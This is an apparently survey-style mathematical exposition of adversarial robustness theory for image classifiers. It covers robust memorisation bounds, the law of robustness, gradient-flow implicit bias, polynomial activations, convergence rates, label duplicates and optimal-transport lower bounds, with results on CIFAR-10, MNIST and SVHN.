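In the first range, the count is the same for a robust fit as for an ordinary one. For CIFAR-10, however, this range ends at a perturbation of about 10⁻⁷. The smallest possible change to a digital image, one brightness step in one colour of one pixel, has size 1/255, nearly 40,000 times larger. Robustness within this range would therefore not protect a stored image against any change.

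For the second range, Kim and colleagues define the error as the probability that a random point of a ball gets the wrong label, and they can make this probability as small as they like. But an adversary can deliberately choose a point in the thin region where the network is wrong, so the result does not establish robust separability at radius ρh. A hidden layer of discontinuous threshold units would remove the error. For ReLU networks, Kim and colleagues point to a construction by Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), which has no error for ρ up to 1/√d and needs layers of width only order log n. By their own count, it uses about n parameters.

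All three constructions begin by projecting the inputs onto m dimensions. Such a projection can shrink the distance between two points by a factor of about √(m/d), but it never enlarges a ball. The projected balls stay disjoint if ρ is at most about 0.4√(m/d).

For small ρ, m can be as low as log n. The network then divides the projected space into a grid, numbers the cells, and memorises one label for each occupied cell. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot number the cells correctly at the walls between them, and every ball has to lie clear of the walls. Shifting the grid can clear the balls, but each of the n balls rules out some of the possible shifts, so the radius has to shrink as n grows. In the second range, the network handles the points in groups, with a different shift for each group, and lets the balls of the other groups cross the walls. For larger ρ, m has to grow in proportion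 to ρ²d. A layer that maps m numbers to m numbers has about m² weights, and the number of layers is proportional to n, so the total number of weights grows in proportion to n d² ρ⁴.

### What no smaller network can do

Kim and colleagues also prove lower bounds, including one on the width of the first hidden layer. On some training sets, that layer must have at least ρ² min(n − 1, d) units, regardless of the size of the later layers.

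To see why, place a − point at the origin and a + point at distance 1 along each of the d coordinate axes. Then h = ½, and the balls have radius ρ/2. Suppose the first layer has m < d units. Its weight matrix maps a subspace of at least d − m dimensions to zero, so adding a vector from this subspace to an input doesn't change the first layer's output. If such a vector connected a point in the ball around the origin to a point in the ball around a + point, the network would give the same output to two inputs that need different labels.

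The displacements from the first ball to the second fill a ball of radius ρ around the + point, so every + point must be at least ρ away from the subspace. There are d such points, and their squared distances from a subspace of d − m dimensions add up to m, so at least one is within √(m/d) of the subspace. Hence ρ ≤ √(m/d), which means m ≥ ρ²d.

This training set is linearly separable, since the coordinates add up to 0 at the origin and to 1 at every other point. The best linear classifier has a radius of 1/(2√d), which is a fraction ρ = 1/√d of the half-distance and equals the bound for a single hidden unit. In 3,072 dimensions, that radius is 0.009, while the half-distance is 0.5. A radius of 0.25, half of the half-distance, requires at least 768 hidden units.

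The other lower bound, on the number of parameters, comes from the VC dimension. Suppose ρ = 1/√2 and we want the network to label (1, 0) as + and (0, 1) as −. We can train it on (1, −1) with the label + and (−1, 1) with the label −. These training points are 2√2 apart, so each ball has radius 1, and (1, 0) lies on the edge of the first ball and (0, 1) on the edge of the second. Because the network is continuous, it must give each target point the label of the ball it touches. Opposite pairs of training points can force the other three labellings in the same way. Robustly memorising two points therefore determines the labels of two others, and for larger ρ in more dimensions it determines about 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. The network therefore needs at least on the order of √(n/(1 − ρ²)) parameters, for ρ up to √(1 − 1/d).

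This bound grows slowly with ρ. It is 2.3 times the bound for an ordinary fit at ρ = 0.9 and about seven times at ρ = 0.99. At the largest ρ it covers, it equals √(nd), which Binghui Li and co-authors proved in 2022 as a bound for sufficiently large ρ, without specifying how large.

The upper and lower bounds on the number of parameters remain far apart. For a data set with the dimensions of CIFAR-10 and an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5, ρ is about 0.35. The width bound then requires 384 units in the first layer, or about 1.2 million parameters in a fully connected network. The construction uses about 7 billion, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Kim and colleagues leave the true number open for all but the smallest ratios.

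The lower bounds also apply only to the hardest training sets. For two points with opposite labels, a linear classifier attains h in any number of dimensions, and real images may be much easier to fit robustly than points on coordinate axes. The requirement of 384 units is also modest, since the narrowest fully connected network in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues had 512. In a convolutional layer, many units share the same weights, so a wide layer can have few parameters.

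### Why the ℓ2 results do not carry over to ℓ∞

The usual attacks on CIFAR-10 limit the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation to 0.031. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by that amount gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.7, which exceeds the ℓ2 half-distance h of 1.4. Even robustness within an ℓ2 radius of h would therefore not guarantee robustness to these attacks.

Kim and colleagues extend their bounds to other norms by comparing balls in one norm with balls in another. For ℓ∞, this comparison loses a factor of √d, and their upper bounds apply only up to ρ = 1/√d. This limit is 0.036 for MNIST and 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, well below the ratios of 0.27, 0.29 and 0.66, respectively, that the usual attack radii require. The nearest-point network covers those ratios but has to store the training set.

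The lower bound on width is stricter in ℓ∞. For every ρ above ½, the first layer needs min(n − 1, d) units on the hardest training sets. The same points on the coordinate axes show why. If the first layer maps any direction to zero, we can scale a vector in that direction, reversing it if necessary, so that its entry of largest magnitude is ½. This vector is then at ℓ∞ distance ½ from one of the + points. For ρ > ½, that is close enough that adding the vector to some point in one ball gives a point in the other, so a robust fit is impossible if the first layer maps even one direction to zero. Of the four data sets in the table of distances, only SVHN has a ratio above ½ at the usual attack radius.

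### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) gives a lower bound for typical random data instead of the hardest training sets. It concerns the Lipschitz constant L of the fitted function, the largest rate at which its output can change with the input. With high probability, every function in a class with p parameters that fits noisy labels closely enough satisfies

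L ≥ √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and on the quality of the fit. With p close to n, which is enough for an ordinary fit, L must be at least of order √d. Keeping L bounded as n and d grow requires about nd parameters, d times as many.

The theorem assumes label noise, meaning that the input does not fully determine the label. "Closely enough" means that the average squared error on the training set is below the variance of this noise, so the function has fitted part of the noise. The inputs must come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, such as the uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere. The weights must also not be extremely large.

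The formula follows from these assumptions by a counting argument. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most inputs, typically varying by about L/√d. The chance that one such function, fixed in advance, matches the noise in n labels is then roughly exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters behaves like a collection of about exp(p) functions, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p), as the law states.

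Without noise, the conclusion can fail. If the labels are a linear function of the input with slope 1, d parameters fit any number of points with L = 1. In the random-label experiments, by contrast, the labels are pure noise. For the small Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 inputs of 2,352 numbers each, √(nd/p) is about 8. This is only a rough indication, because the formula omits constants and images are not spread evenly over a sphere.

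The nd coordinates of the training points determine the function f of Yang and colleagues, so it has about as many parameters as the law requires. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/h, because a perturbation of size s changes each of the two distances by at most s. When h is of order 1 and the labels are noisy, no class with far fewer parameters can fit the data as smoothly.

A network with a large Lipschitz constant can still have a large robust radius. By the conversion in the previous section, a network that returns +1 or −1 at the training points has a radius of at least 1/L, but the true radius may be much larger. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, we can multiply the output of the first network by 1,000 and cut it off at +1 and −1. The new network has L = 2,000, so the conversion guarantees a radius of only 0.0005, but the network still changes sign at 1.5 and 2.5, so its true radius is ½. The law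 therefore rules out small networks that are smooth everywhere, but it allows small networks that change steeply at a safe distance from the training points.

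## Whether training a network that fits the data makes it robust

A large ReLU network that fits a training set can have a robust radius close to the half-distance h or close to zero. Training determines which, and ordinary training tends to produce fragile networks, as Szegedy and co-authors observed for deep networks in 2013.

For linear classifiers, gradient descent on separable data tends to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin, which is the most robust to ℓ2 perturbations. A similar theorem holds for many neural networks, but it concerns a different margin.

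### The margin that training enlarges

Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved the theorem in two papers published by 2020. It covers homogeneous networks, meaning that multiplying all the parameters θ by a positive number α multiplies the output by α^L, for some fixed L. A two-layer ReLU network

φ(x) = the sum over hidden units j of v_j σ(w_j·x + b_j)

is homogeneous with L = 2, because the factor α enters once in each layer. Adding a constant to the output would break this, since the constant would grow only by a factor of α.

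The parameter margin is the smallest correct output y_i φ(x_i) on the training set, divided by ‖θ‖^L. Maximising it is equivalent to the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i φ(x_i) ≥ 1 for all i.

This looks like the norm problem for linear classifiers, but ‖θ‖ now covers the weights and offsets of every layer.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) restates the theorem for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the exponential or logistic loss is at some moment low enough that the network classifies every training point correctly, then the loss tends to zero, the parameters grow without bound, and their direction converges to that of a stationary point of the problem above. The theorem does not restrict the data or the width of the network. Fitting the training set therefore replaces linear separability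 as the condition, which is the best theoretical support for dropping the separability assumption.

A stationary point only has to satisfy first-order conditions, which here require θ to be a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the gradients of y_i φ(x_i) at the training points where that product is exactly 1. For linear classifiers the problem is convex, so every stationary point is an optimum. For networks it is not convex, and Vardi and colleagues note that a stationary point may not be even a local optimum. Even a global optimum need not be robust, because the parameter margin is not a distance in input space.

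Four points show both gaps. Let the inputs be the unit vectors e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ in four dimensions, with e₁ and e₂ labelled + and the other two labelled −, and consider networks without offsets. One possible network has a hidden unit for each point, and another has a hidden unit for each class:

σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(x₃) − σ(x₄) and σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₃ + x₄).

Both networks return exactly +1 and −1 on the training points. Dividing the weights evenly between the layers leaves the functions unchanged and makes ½‖θ‖² equal to 4 for the network with a unit per point and about 2.83 for the network with a unit per class. Both are stationary points if we take the slope of σ at zero to be zero, as the conditions allow, but only the network with a unit per class is an optimum. It is also less robust, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the other network and a half-distance of 0.71.

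### Training points that are nearly orthogonal

Vardi and colleagues prove that the same conflict can be severe in high dimensions. They consider m training inputs of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another. Each label belongs to at least a fraction c of the points, and m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs.

A very robust two-layer network exists for such data. It has one hidden unit per training point, with a negative offset that keeps the unit inactive at all the other training points. If no inner product between two different training points exceeds d/2, this network still classifies every training point correctly under ℓ2 perturbations of size up to √d/8.

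Gradient flow does not find a network of this kind. At every stationary point of the parameter-margin problem, whatever the network's width, a single vector z flips all the training predictions when we subtract it from the + points and add it to the − points. It is a multiple of the sum of all y_i x_i, and its length is of order √(d/m)/c. If the inner products stay bounded and m grows in proportion to d, the length of z stays bounded while the radius of the robust network grows as √d. For about √d/log d random points on the sphere, z has length roughly d^(1/4).

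The proof depends on the first-order conditions, which force every hidden weight vector to be a combination of training inputs:

w_j = v_j · the sum over i of λ_i y_i s_ij x_i,

where λ_i ≥ 0 and s_ij is the slope of unit j at x_i, a number between 0 and 1. A unit that raises the output (v_j > 0) therefore has positive coefficients on + points and negative ones on − points, and a unit that lowers the output has the reverse. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, subtracting z from a + point reduces the input to every raising unit and increases the input to every lowering unit. Some lowering units may be inactive at first, so part of z only brings their inputs up to zero. The rest then pushes the output from 1 to −1 or below. Every training point contributes to this change, while the length of the sum of the y_i x_i grows only as √m, so a short perturbation is enough.

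Vardi and colleagues also compare two networks. The inputs x_j are √d times the d standard basis vectors, half with each label. The robust network has hidden weights 2x_j/d and offsets of −1, and its radius is √d/2. The second network halves the hidden weights and removes the offsets, which keeps all the training outputs at +1 or −1 and lowers ‖θ‖, so the parameter margin grows. But every input now lies exactly at the activation threshold of all the other units, so a small perturbation can activate half of them at once. The radius falls from 5 to 1.4 for d = 100, and from 50 to 1.4 for d = 10,000.

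The theorem applies only when the number of training points, m, is smaller than the input dimension, d, so Vardi and colleagues tested larger training sets. They trained two-layer networks on random inputs with random labels, with d from 100 to 1,000 and up to d^1.5 training points, until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. In every case, a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predictions for all the points whose output toward the correct label was within 10% of the smallest. These points made up at least 92% of the training set. In another experiment with m = d, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

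### Clusters of training points

Orthogonal training points are a poor model of images, because many images resemble one another. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) instead use k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. Each example is a centre plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation at most 1 per coordinate, and all examples in a cluster share a label. The training set can be much larger than d.

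A two-layer network with one hidden unit per cluster classifies almost all new examples correctly and keeps their labels under ℓ2 perturbations up to √d/8. Stationary points of the parameter-margin problem also classify almost all new examples correctly, but a single perturbation of order √(d/k)/c changes nearly all of those predictions. This holds for any width, even when the network has far more parameters than training examples. By the law of robustness, a smooth fit to noisy labels needs many parameters, but on clustered data, having many parameters does not make gradient flow converge to a robust network.

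Frei and colleagues also show that such data are linearly separable with high probability. If the centres are exactly orthogonal and each class has k/2 of them, the closest points of the two convex hulls are the class averages. The best linear classifier for the centres then has a radius of half the distance between these averages, which is √(d/k). Up to a constant factor, the trained network is no more robust than this linear classifier, although another network of the same kind has a radius of order √d.

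The theorem's assumptions are hard to satisfy at realistic dimensions. They limit the number of clusters, k, by an amount that depends on the dimension d, the noise and the inner products of the cluster centres. At d = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, no k is allowed if the noise has standard deviation 1, even when the centres are exactly orthogonal. Reducing the standard deviation to 1/√d allows at most nine clusters. The theorem describes what happens as d grows, and we cannot apply it directly to an image data set.

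It also describes only the limit of training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead analyse gradient descent over a finite time, for exactly orthogonal centres, small initial weights and fixed output weights. They prove that the weights of each hidden unit approach a nearly uniform average of cluster centres. Such a network classifies clean examples well, because a new example has a large inner product with the average for its class. It is not robust at radii of order √(d/k), because a perturbation in the direction opposite to the average affects the response to all clusters of the class at once.

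More detailed labels can prevent the averaging. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that if the network learns to predict which of the k clusters an example belongs to, its hidden units learn individual cluster centres, and the two-class classifier derived from it is robust at radii of order √d. The inputs are unchanged, and both tasks are separable. They also report that finer labels improved robustness on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. But someone must identify the clusters, and natural images may not divide cleanly into them.

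### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two labels and change the hidden units instead. Their polynomial ReLU network computes

φ(x) = the sum over j of v_j σ(w_j·x)^p / ‖w_j‖^(p−1).

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU network without offsets. For an input x of length 1, increasing p from 1 multiplies each unit's output by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine between x and w_j, so a unit responds strongly only to inputs nearly aligned with its weights. The network is homogeneous with L = 2 for every p.

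The data have K clusters with orthonormal centres (length 1 and at right angles to one another). If the noise is small, a ReLU network whose units point at the two class averages has a critical ℓ2 radius of 1/√K, meaning that it withstands almost any smaller perturbation, but a slightly larger one is enough to change most predictions. A polynomial network with p ≥ 2 whose units point at individual centres has a critical radius of √2/2 (about 0.71) for any K, which is half the distance between two centres.

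The value of p affects which directions the units learn. When the initial weights are small, they first change mainly in direction. A unit with v_j > 0 turns towards a weighted sum of the training points that activate it. The sum subtracts the − points and weights each point by the (p − 1)th power of its cosine with w_j. Suppose only two points activate the unit, the + centres e₁ and e₂, and w_j lies between them at 30 degrees from e₁.

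- With p = 1 the centres have equal weight and their sum is at 45 degrees, so the unit turns towards the average.
- With p = 2 the sum points along w_j, and the unit does not turn.
- With p = 3 the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the sum is at about 18 degrees, and the unit turns towards e₁.

In 2024 Min and Vidal proved only part of this. When the network is trained on the centres themselves, a + unit that starts close enough to its class average stays close to it during the early phase if p = 1. If p ≥ 3, no unit enters that neighbourhood from outside. They conjectured that full training leads to the class averages for p = 1 and to the individual centres for p ≥ 3, up to some maximum p. In an experiment with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the trained networks came close to the predicted classifiers for p = 1 and p = 3.

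The parameter norm also explains why p matters. The table below compares five networks for 20 orthonormal centres, ten in each class. Each network returns +1 or −1 at the centres, and its weights are divided evenly between the layers.

| Hidden units | Number of units | ½‖θ‖² | ℓ2 radius at the centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no offsets | one per class | 6.3 | 0.22 |
| ReLU, no offsets | one per cluster | 20 | 0.30 |
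| ReLU, with negative offsets | one per cluster | 45 | 0.50 |
| Polynomial, p = 3 | one per class | 63 | 0.22 |
| Polynomial, p = 3 | one per cluster | 20 | 0.71 |

Among the ReLU networks, those with a smaller parameter norm have a smaller radius, so increasing the parameter margin reduces robustness. With p = 3, the network with one unit per cluster has both the smaller norm and the larger radius. All these networks fit the same separable data, but the activation determines whether a larger parameter margin increases or reduces robustness.

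Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove the conjecture for every p > 2, with some changes to the set-up. (A GMM, or Gaussian mixture model, is a mixture of normally distributed clusters.) They use the squared loss, equal numbers of examples per cluster and small initial weights whose norms match across the two layers. If the noise is small enough, gradient flow then reaches a classifier that withstands nearly every perturbation shorter than √2/2. No classifier can do better, because perturbations of that length can make any classifier err on a fraction of examples at least equal to the smaller class's share of the clusters. The proof does not use the parameter-margin theorem, which requires the exponential or logistic loss.

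In the main experiment, with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a polynomial network with p = 3 achieved nearly optimal robustness after training without adversarial examples. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and logistic regression all failed to learn a robust classifier. Adding depth or using just any curved activation is therefore not enough. The polynomial units worked because they suit data in which each cluster has its own direction.

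The evidence from real images is weaker. In 2024 Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden units to decide whether MNIST digits were even or odd, so each digit formed a natural cluster within its class. Larger values of p made the networks more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on unperturbed images. But the hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the proven mechanism does not explain the gain in robustness. Min and Vidal suspect that the polynomial units help by preserving more distinct patterns within each class.

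### The right limit, reached too slowly

Averaging does no harm when each class has only one cluster. With K = 2, the radii 1/√K and √2/2 are equal, and in general averaging shrinks the radius by a factor of √(K/2). Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study an even simpler case, with one training point per class. The points are 1, labelled +, and −1, labelled −, and the network is

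φ(x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂).

Once the exponential loss is below 0.5, gradient flow tends to the direction w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = ½ and w₂ = −½. This network's boundary is at zero, so its robust radius is 1, equal to h. In this example the parameter margin and the robust radius agree.

Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a fixed step size η of up to 0.5 has the same limit. But for almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5, the difference between the robust radius and 1 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t after t steps. Linear classifiers converge equally slowly because their weights grow logarithmically. A network's offsets could in principle move the boundary to the right place much sooner, so slow weight growth alone does not imply slow convergence for a network.

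Here they do not. Eventually each unit is active only at the training point with its own label. From then on, each step adds the same amount to w₁ and b₁, and it subtracts from w₂ exactly what it adds to b₂. The differences w₁ − b₁ and the sums w₂ + b₂ therefore keep their values. The boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows as ln t. Unless that constant is zero, x* approaches zero only as fast as 1/ln t.

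For example, let the starting weights be w₁ = 2.75 and w₂ = −0.25, with starting offsets of zero and η = 0.1. The network's boundary starts at zero, which gives the best possible radius. Training lowers the radius to about 0.79 after 250 steps, because the − point has the larger loss and its unit's offset grows faster. The radius recovers to 0.92 after 10 million steps, but reaching 0.99 takes more than 10^54 steps. The loss falls throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the lost robustness.

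These starting weights are unusually unequal, but Smorodinsky and colleagues show that a standard random initialisation also leads to slow convergence with a probability that does not shrink over time. They simulated 10,000 such starts, and 2,368 reached a small loss. In the other runs, at least one of the two weights started with the wrong sign, and training never fitted these two points.

Slow weight growth can also affect robustness when the data occupy only part of the input space. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), cited by Smorodinsky and colleagues, study adversarial examples for two-layer ReLU networks when the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Each gradient step changes a hidden unit's weights only by a combination of training inputs. The part of the weights orthogonal to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value, and a perturbation that leaves the subspace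 changes the unit's input through that part. Its effect becomes negligible only when the other weights have grown much larger.

For linear classifiers, some methods approach the best margin faster than gradient descent. Scaling the step size by the inverse of the loss reduces the gap to that margin at a rate of 1/t, and a method that also rescales the weights reduces it exponentially. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in a ReLU network such large steps might overshoot or switch units off permanently, and that the faster methods may not converge to the same limit as gradient descent.

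Increasing the step size during training can still work in simple cases. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues started with a step size of 10⁻⁵ and multiplied it by 1.1 every 100 steps. On the two-point example above, this schedule would reach a radius of 0.99 after about 134,000 steps in exact arithmetic, instead of 10⁵⁴. On clustered data, it would only bring a ReLU network to a non-robust limit sooner.

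## Where the separability assumption fails in practice

The theorem on the parameter margin assumes a network that labels every training point correctly. For some training sets, no network of any size does this. For others, such a network exists, but the usual training methods do not reach it, or practitioners deliberately stop short of it. Some of these failures leave the maximally robust classifier undefined, while others only reduce the radius that training achieves.

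### Identical inputs with different labels

A function gives each input only one label, so if even one input appears in the training data with two different labels, no function can satisfy the definition at any radius, including zero. This holds for linear classifiers and for networks of any size.

Yang and colleagues found one duplicated image among the 73,257 training images in SVHN, with one copy labelled 1 and the other 5. They found three duplicated images among the 257,748 training images in Restricted ImageNet, each with one copy labelled as a cat and the other as a dog.

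In *OCCAM*, Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan (2025) looked for such duplicates in samples of other data sets. They found three among 20,000 CIFAR-100 images, four among 40,000 images from Tiny ImageNet (a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet), and none in CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they report a "noise frequency" of 8 in 40,000, apparently counted the same way. Park and colleagues reported contradictory distances for CIFAR-100, and the duplicates found there support their ℓ2 figure of zero.

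A sample understates the number of duplicates, because a pair is detectable only if both copies are in the sample. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, so a random sample of 40,000 includes both copies of about 16% of the pairs. If the four duplicates in the sample are four pairs, the full training set would contain about 25 pairs.

Ding and colleagues conclude that standard image data sets are clean enough to justify assuming a positive distance between classes. A single image duplicated across classes violates that assumption, but a few such exceptions hardly affect their results, because they estimate a classifier's accuracy on new images from its results on similar ones and average over many images. A robust radius, however, is a minimum over all training points, so one exception is enough to determine it.

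A contradictory pair also prevents the training loss from approaching zero. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The combined loss on the two SVHN copies is smallest when the network gives each of their labels a probability of ½, and it is then 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The average loss over the training set therefore can't fall below about 0.000019. This is too small to notice on a loss curve, but the theorems on maximum-margin training assume that the loss can approach zero. When it can't, the limiting decision boundary can pass through the contradictory point, as it did in the earlier linear example, where (0, 1) occurred once with each label.

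The obvious remedy is to remove the examples that break separability. Before measuring the class distances in SVHN, Yang and colleagues removed one very noisy image and both copies of an image that appeared twice with different labels. Removing only one copy would also have made the labels consistent, but someone would have had to decide which label was right. If they chose wrongly, a robust classifier would have to assign the wrong label throughout the ball around the image.

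Removing examples narrows the guarantee, which no longer covers the removed inputs. It also requires a rule for when to stop. Exact duplicates are easy to identify, but a mislabelled image that is merely very close to an image of another class can also make h almost zero. Yang and co-authors had earlier proposed adversarial pruning, which removes training examples until the classes are at least 2r apart, for an r chosen in advance.

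If the + points lie at 0, 3 and 6 on the real line and the − points at 7, 10 and 16, half the smallest distance between the classes is 0.5. Removing the point at 7 raises it to 2, and removing the point at 10 as well raises it to 5. The largest possible radius depends on how many examples are removed. Pruning therefore reintroduces the need to choose a radius in advance, which the definition of Faghri and colleagues avoids.

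### Overlapping balls

Even without identical inputs that have different labels, no classifier is robust on all training points at a radius of h or more, where h is half the smallest distance between training points with different labels, because the balls around some of these points then overlap. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to calculate the minimum number of points on which any classifier must fail to be robust at a given radius, for two classes of equal size.

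Two training points with different labels conflict if they are at most 2ε apart. The ε-balls around them share a point, so every classifier makes a mistake in at least one of the two balls. If M conflicting pairs have no training points in common, every classifier fails on at least M points. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that, for the largest such M, some classifier fails on exactly M points. They derive this from optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty for a move is 0 if it covers at most 2ε and 1 otherwise.

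Suppose the + points are at 0, 1 and 2, the − points are at 1.5, 10 and 11, and ε = 1. All three conflicts involve the point at 1.5, so M = 1. A classifier that misclassifies this point can be robust on the other five. For two classes, M is also the smallest number of examples that pruning must remove.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, which in CIFAR-10 are cats and horses. They computed the distance for all four million cross-class pairs, marked the pairs at most 2ε apart, and found M with a standard matching routine. The table gives their results for ℓ∞ perturbations.

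| Data set | Radius at which errors become unavoidable | Radius up to which robust training worked |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | just above 0.2 | 0.1 |

The last figure is the largest radius at which published defences had shown robust classification on CIFAR-10 as of 2019. All the radii in the middle column are far above the usual attack radii. In *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019), Pydi and Jog proved essentially the same formula and applied it to pairs of classes from four image data sets. According to Yang and colleagues, both studies found a lower bound of zero at typical perturbation sizes.

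The value for CIFAR-10 is about twice the half-distance of 0.106 for the whole training set. One reason is that the half-distance depends on the closest pair from any two of the ten classes. Another is that a sample of 2,000 of the 5,000 images in each class would contain both members of a given pair only about 16% of the time. Overlap in the full data set therefore starts at a smaller radius than the table suggests, although it may at first affect very few images.

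For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the unavoidable error jumps from almost zero to 50% at a perturbation radius of 0.5. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of that size can turn every image into the same uniform grey, making it impossible for a classifier or a person to tell a 3 from a 7.

At a radius of 0.45, an attack can raise the black pixels to 0.45 and lower the white ones to 0.55, leaving a tenth of the original contrast. A classifier that compares each pixel with 0.5 could recover a digit that was originally pure black and white, but a person might not be able to read it. A lower bound of zero therefore shows only that some classifier can keep the training labels, not that people would still assign them to the perturbed images.

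For ℓ2 perturbations, Bhagoji and colleagues found a gap between the loss of adversarially trained networks and the lowest possible loss. Training stopped converging above a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. They suspect that at these radii many perturbed training points are close to the decision boundary. Training failed at the smallest radius on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 needs a much larger perturbation than the other two datasets before no classifier can do better than guessing. The radius at which training fails therefore does not reliably indicate the radius at which the data make robustness impossible.

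When class distributions overlap, errors increase gradually with the perturbation radius. Pydi and Jog calculate the lowest possible error for pairs of normal distributions. For means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, this error is 2.3% without perturbations, 16% at a radius of 1 and 50% from a radius of 2 onwards. The best boundary is at zero for every radius below 2, so robustness does not require a different classifier in this example.

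Perturbations move the best decision boundaries when the classes have unequal spreads. For two equally likely classes, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best boundaries without perturbations are at about ±1.36. With perturbations of radius 0.5, they move to about ±2.35, and the lowest possible error is about 46%. Keeping the old boundaries under these perturbations would give an error of about 52%, which is worse than always predicting the same label.

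With more than two classes, a single point can lie in balls around examples from three or more classes, which greatly increases the computation needed. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024) computes bounds for all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 images per class. Including overlaps between three classes barely changed the bounds when the unavoidable error was below 30%. The paper recommends training with a smaller radius if the unavoidable error is as high as 20%, so overlaps between pairs of classes account for nearly all of the unavoidable error at the radii that matter in practice.

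These calculations count errors, but networks are usually trained on a loss such as cross-entropy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to such losses. For two classes, the argument about duplicates gives a simple bound. When an attack moves both points of a conflict to a shared input, the network gives them the same output, so their combined cross-entropy is at least 2 ln 2. With M separate conflicts among n training points, the average adversarial loss is therefore at least (2 ln 2)M/n, or about 1.39M/n.

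When there is overlap, the theorems on adversarial training that assume robust separability at the training radius no longer apply. The definition of a maximally robust classifier remains valid because it requires only the largest attainable radius. The theorems on ordinary linear training also still hold if the data are linearly separable.

### Robust fits that training does not reach

The usual attack radii are below h, so overlap cannot explain why trained networks fail at these radii on their own training images. In 2020, Yang and colleagues reported networks' accuracy on attacked test images and how much higher it was on attacked training images. Adding the two figures gives the accuracy on attacked training images, which the table shows in per cent.

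| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary training, unperturbed | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, unperturbed | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 100.00 | 85.73 | 99.98 | 99.95 |
| SVHN, 0.031 | 100.00 | 3.53 | 96.79 | 79.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 99.84 | 93.45 |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | 97.72 | 7.43 | 96.22 | 90.48 |

The attack took ten gradient steps, and a stronger one might find more failures, so the accuracy figures for attacked images are upper limits. The 100.00% for SVHN is rounded and must include at least one error, because of the duplicated image. On Restricted ImageNet, even an ordinarily trained network misclassified 2.28% of the unperturbed training images, or almost 6,000.

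The CIFAR-10 results show how strict the definition of maximal robustness is. The adversarially trained network misclassified about 80 of the 50,000 unperturbed training images, so it violates the constraints even at ε = 0 and has no robust radius. The ordinarily trained network satisfies them at ε = 0, if its 100.00% training accuracy is exact, and is therefore the only candidate of the two, even though the attack changed its prediction on almost every image.

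As in the random-label experiments, a failure to fit the attacked images does not prove that the network is too small. On CIFAR-10, a method called robust self-training, which adds the loss on unperturbed images to a weighted loss on attacked ones, reached 75.8% accuracy on attacked training images when that weight was lowest. TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output near each image, reached 94.3%. Both methods trained the same network on the same images, so the network's size cannot explain the lower result.

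An improvement with a larger network also does not prove that the smaller one lacked capacity. On MNIST, TRADES with its strongest penalty reached 94.1% with a small network and 99.5% with a larger one, but adversarial training of the same small network reached 99.9%.

As a proof of concept, Yang and colleagues trained standard architectures on the test images. The CIFAR-10 network then withstood the attack on 99.99% of images, and the SVHN network on 99.90%. They used robust self-training with a weight of 2, which had reached only 85.3% on the CIFAR-10 training images in the main experiment. For the proof of concept, they switched the optimiser from stochastic gradient descent to Adam, raised the initial learning rate and halved the number of passes over the data.

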